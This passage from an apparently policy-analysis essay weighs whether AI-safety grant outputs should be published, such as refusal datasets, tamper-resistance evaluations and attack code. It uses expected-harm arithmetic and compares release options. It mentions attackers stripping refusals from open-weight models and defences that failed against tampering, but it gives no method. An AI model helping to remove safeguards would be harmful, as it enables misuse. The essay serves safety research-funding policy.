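The funder can also insist on a demanding test. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025) requires applicants who want to make models forget dangerous information to test the result against someone who has full access to the weights and lacks only the information itself. This makes the evaluation more valuable because developers can rely on a good result, though it doesn't make the defence more likely to work.

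### Rare disasters

An average of $10,000 per removal could leave out a very small chance of disaster. Suppose one removal in ten million leads to a catastrophe that does $1 trillion of damage. This adds $100,000 to the expected harm of every removal, so H rises to $110,000. The safeguard cost of the refusal dataset then rises from $360,000 to $3.96 million, which is more than the dataset's total benefit.

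A funder who makes this change should also reconsider the benefits, because a model that never learned to refuse can do the same harm as one whose refusals were removed. If the refusal dataset prevented catastrophes in proportion, its benefit would also be 11 times as large, and publication would still be a good idea.

But refusals probably don't prevent catastrophes in proportion. They work best against careless or casual users, while someone determined to cause a catastrophe can remove them from an open-weight model or start with an altered copy. The three extra removals each month come from people who couldn't manage without the dataset, and these people seem less likely than average to be able to build a weapon. The first point lowers the estimated benefit of publishing and the second lowers the estimated cost, but none of the evidence shows which effect is larger.

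Most of the benefit of the tamper-resistance work comes from preventing removals, so a higher H increases both the benefit and the cost. If both grew tenfold, the net value would rise from $720,000 to $7.2 million, and the grant would easily be worth its price. A funder who worries mainly about rare disasters therefore has a good reason to support this work even if most attempts fail.

### Evidence for the benefits

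The case for outside checking is fairly strong. Outsiders needed the released data and models to discover that many of HH-RLHF's "harmless" replies were poor and that some defences against tampering achieved little. Without these checks, developers who trusted the original claims about the defences might have released models believing they were hard to tamper with.

These checks corrected mistakes, but a correction prevents harm only if a developer then fixes the data, drops the defence or decides not to release a model. This doesn't always happen. For example, Chang and colleagues were still using prompts from HH-RLHF in 2026, although they ignored the labels and removed many of the broken examples.

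Reproduction has clear scientific benefits. Djuhera and colleagues could compare preference datasets fairly because they could reuse Tülu 3's instruction tuning. But the improved mixture they then built also made models more capable, so a funder would count the same work as both a benefit and a cost.

The evidence on developers without safety teams is more mixed. The Tülu 3 test without safety prompts suggests that a developer with no such data could gain a lot by downloading some. But the test measured benchmark performance, not harm, and it doesn't show how many developers had no safety data.

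Counting adopters can also mislead. Rufus-Air used HH-RLHF, but a funder that counted it as a safety adopter would credit the dataset with preventing harm, when the clearest measured result was better creative writing.

Publishing work also makes a monopoly on powerful AI less likely. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add that widely available models help independent and poorly funded safety researchers. Their point is about releasing weights, but it applies to alignment methods too. The formula has no separate term for it, so a funder who finds it convincing should increase b.

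### Ways to release the work

A funder could consider at least five options for the refusal dataset, not only publishing everything or publishing nothing. The shares in this table are guesses. The last column accounts for the one-in-ten-million chance of a catastrophe but leaves the benefits unchanged.

| Option | Benefit kept | Cost kept | Net value | Net value with rare disasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
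| Full release | 100% | 100% | $2.64m | −$0.96m |
| Data only for approved users | 70% | 25% | $2.01m | $1.11m |
| Full release without the unsafe answers | 90% | 10% | $2.66m | $2.30m |
| Full release after six months | 50% | 50% | $1.32m | −$0.48m |
| Results without the data | 10% | 0% | $0.30m | $0.30m |

Withholding the unsafe answers looks best in both cases. It makes preference training harder, because that method needs a worse answer to compare with the better one. But developers can write their own bad answers or use the refusals for instruction tuning, which gave Tülu 3 most of its safety. So the answers that would help an attacker most are probably not the ones developers most need.

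**Approving each user** keeps the whole dataset available to people with a good reason to want it. But small developers without safety teams, whom the dataset is meant to help, may not bother to apply. One approved user can also end the protection by posting a copy. If that happened in the first month, the result would be close to a full release.

Delay is never the best choice in this simple model. Waiting six of the twelve months halves both the benefit and the cost, so it's better to publish now if publication does more good than harm, and not to publish at all if it does more harm. Delay helps only when someone uses the time. For instance, a company could fix the weaknesses in a model it runs on its own servers before explaining how it trained the model.

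**Publishing results without the data** loses most of a dataset's value, because nobody can train a model on a description of it. This approach suits a tampering evaluation much better, because governments and other companies can learn from the results that a defence failed without having the code that broke it. If withholding the attack code removed the entire safeguard cost of the tamper-resistance work and kept all of the benefit, the net value would rise from $720,000 to $1.26 million, enough to justify the grant.

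To check a claim that a defense works, other researchers need the defended model and a detailed description of the tests. A funder could pay the original researchers to run the tests on request, which would keep some of the benefit of publishing the code without giving it to everyone.

The funder also has to check that its contract fits the chosen option. Under the DSIT agreement, a researcher who withholds some data has still given the ministry a licence to publish and sublicense it. A promise to limit access is therefore incomplete unless the ministry agrees to the same limits. AISI says the agreement is typically not negotiable, so the ministry would probably have to change the standard terms.

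### A simple rule or an estimate for each grant

The simplest rule is that grantees should publish everything. Researchers can plan around it, outsiders can check whether they complied, and the funder's staff don't have to guess how much harm an altered model does. Shevlane and Dafoe's advice to choose a policy that would suit the whole field also favours a rule, since many funders making separate exceptions could each overlook the effect of the others' exceptions.

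Estimates are also easy to skew. The applicant usually knows the most about the inputs and has an incentive to predict many adopters and few attackers. In the safety-training example, lowering the assumed rise in removals from 6% to 2% adds $1.44 million to the net value, and a grant officer would have little basis for choosing between the two percentages.

The case for estimates is that a few projects may do most of the harm. A rule that is right for 57 grants out of 60 could still cause serious harm if the other three go badly wrong. The four examples also suggest that labels such as "dataset" or "method" are a poor guide. The two datasets both consist of prompts and answers but have opposite results.

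A rough calculation favours a mixture. Suppose a funder makes 60 grants, and three of them would each do $1 million of net harm under a rule of full publication. Carefully estimating the effects of publication takes $10,000 of staff time per grant, or $600,000 in total. If the estimates prevent half of the harm, they save $1.5 million, for a net gain of $900,000.

Suppose the funder publishes by default but uses a short checklist to pick 12 grants for a careful estimate, which costs $120,000. If two of the three harmful grants are among the 12 and the estimates again catch half of the harm from those two, the net gain is $880,000. That is almost as much as the gain from estimating every grant, for a fifth of the work. If only one grant in 60 is harmful, estimating every grant loses $100,000 on average, while using the checklist still gains about $210,000.

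A funder could use the checklist to ask whether the release would include dangerous answers or ready-to-run attack code, and whether the applicant expects it to make ordinary models more capable than the best public alternative does. Of the four examples, only the account of safety training might not need a full estimate, depending on how much general training advice it contained. Exempting it seems reasonable given the evidence that attackers don't need such accounts, but a funder should revisit the exemption if new defences depend on secrecy.

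A funder can also make some of these judgements once for a whole programme, as Coefficient Giving did for forecasting tools. This takes even less work, and researchers learn what the funder is worried about before they apply. It works best when the projects are similar. A call for preference datasets might be narrow enough, but Open Philanthropy's safety call covered 21 research areas, from finding inputs that make models misbehave to the theory of how models generalise.

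A funder's terms will have less effect if researchers can easily get the same money elsewhere without them. Each member of the Alignment Project coalition may score applications by its own criteria and use its own contracts. If one member required researchers to withhold dangerous answers and another didn't, an applicant who disliked the requirement could seek funding from the second. The coalition could prevent this by agreeing on the checklist and its consequences before opening the next round.
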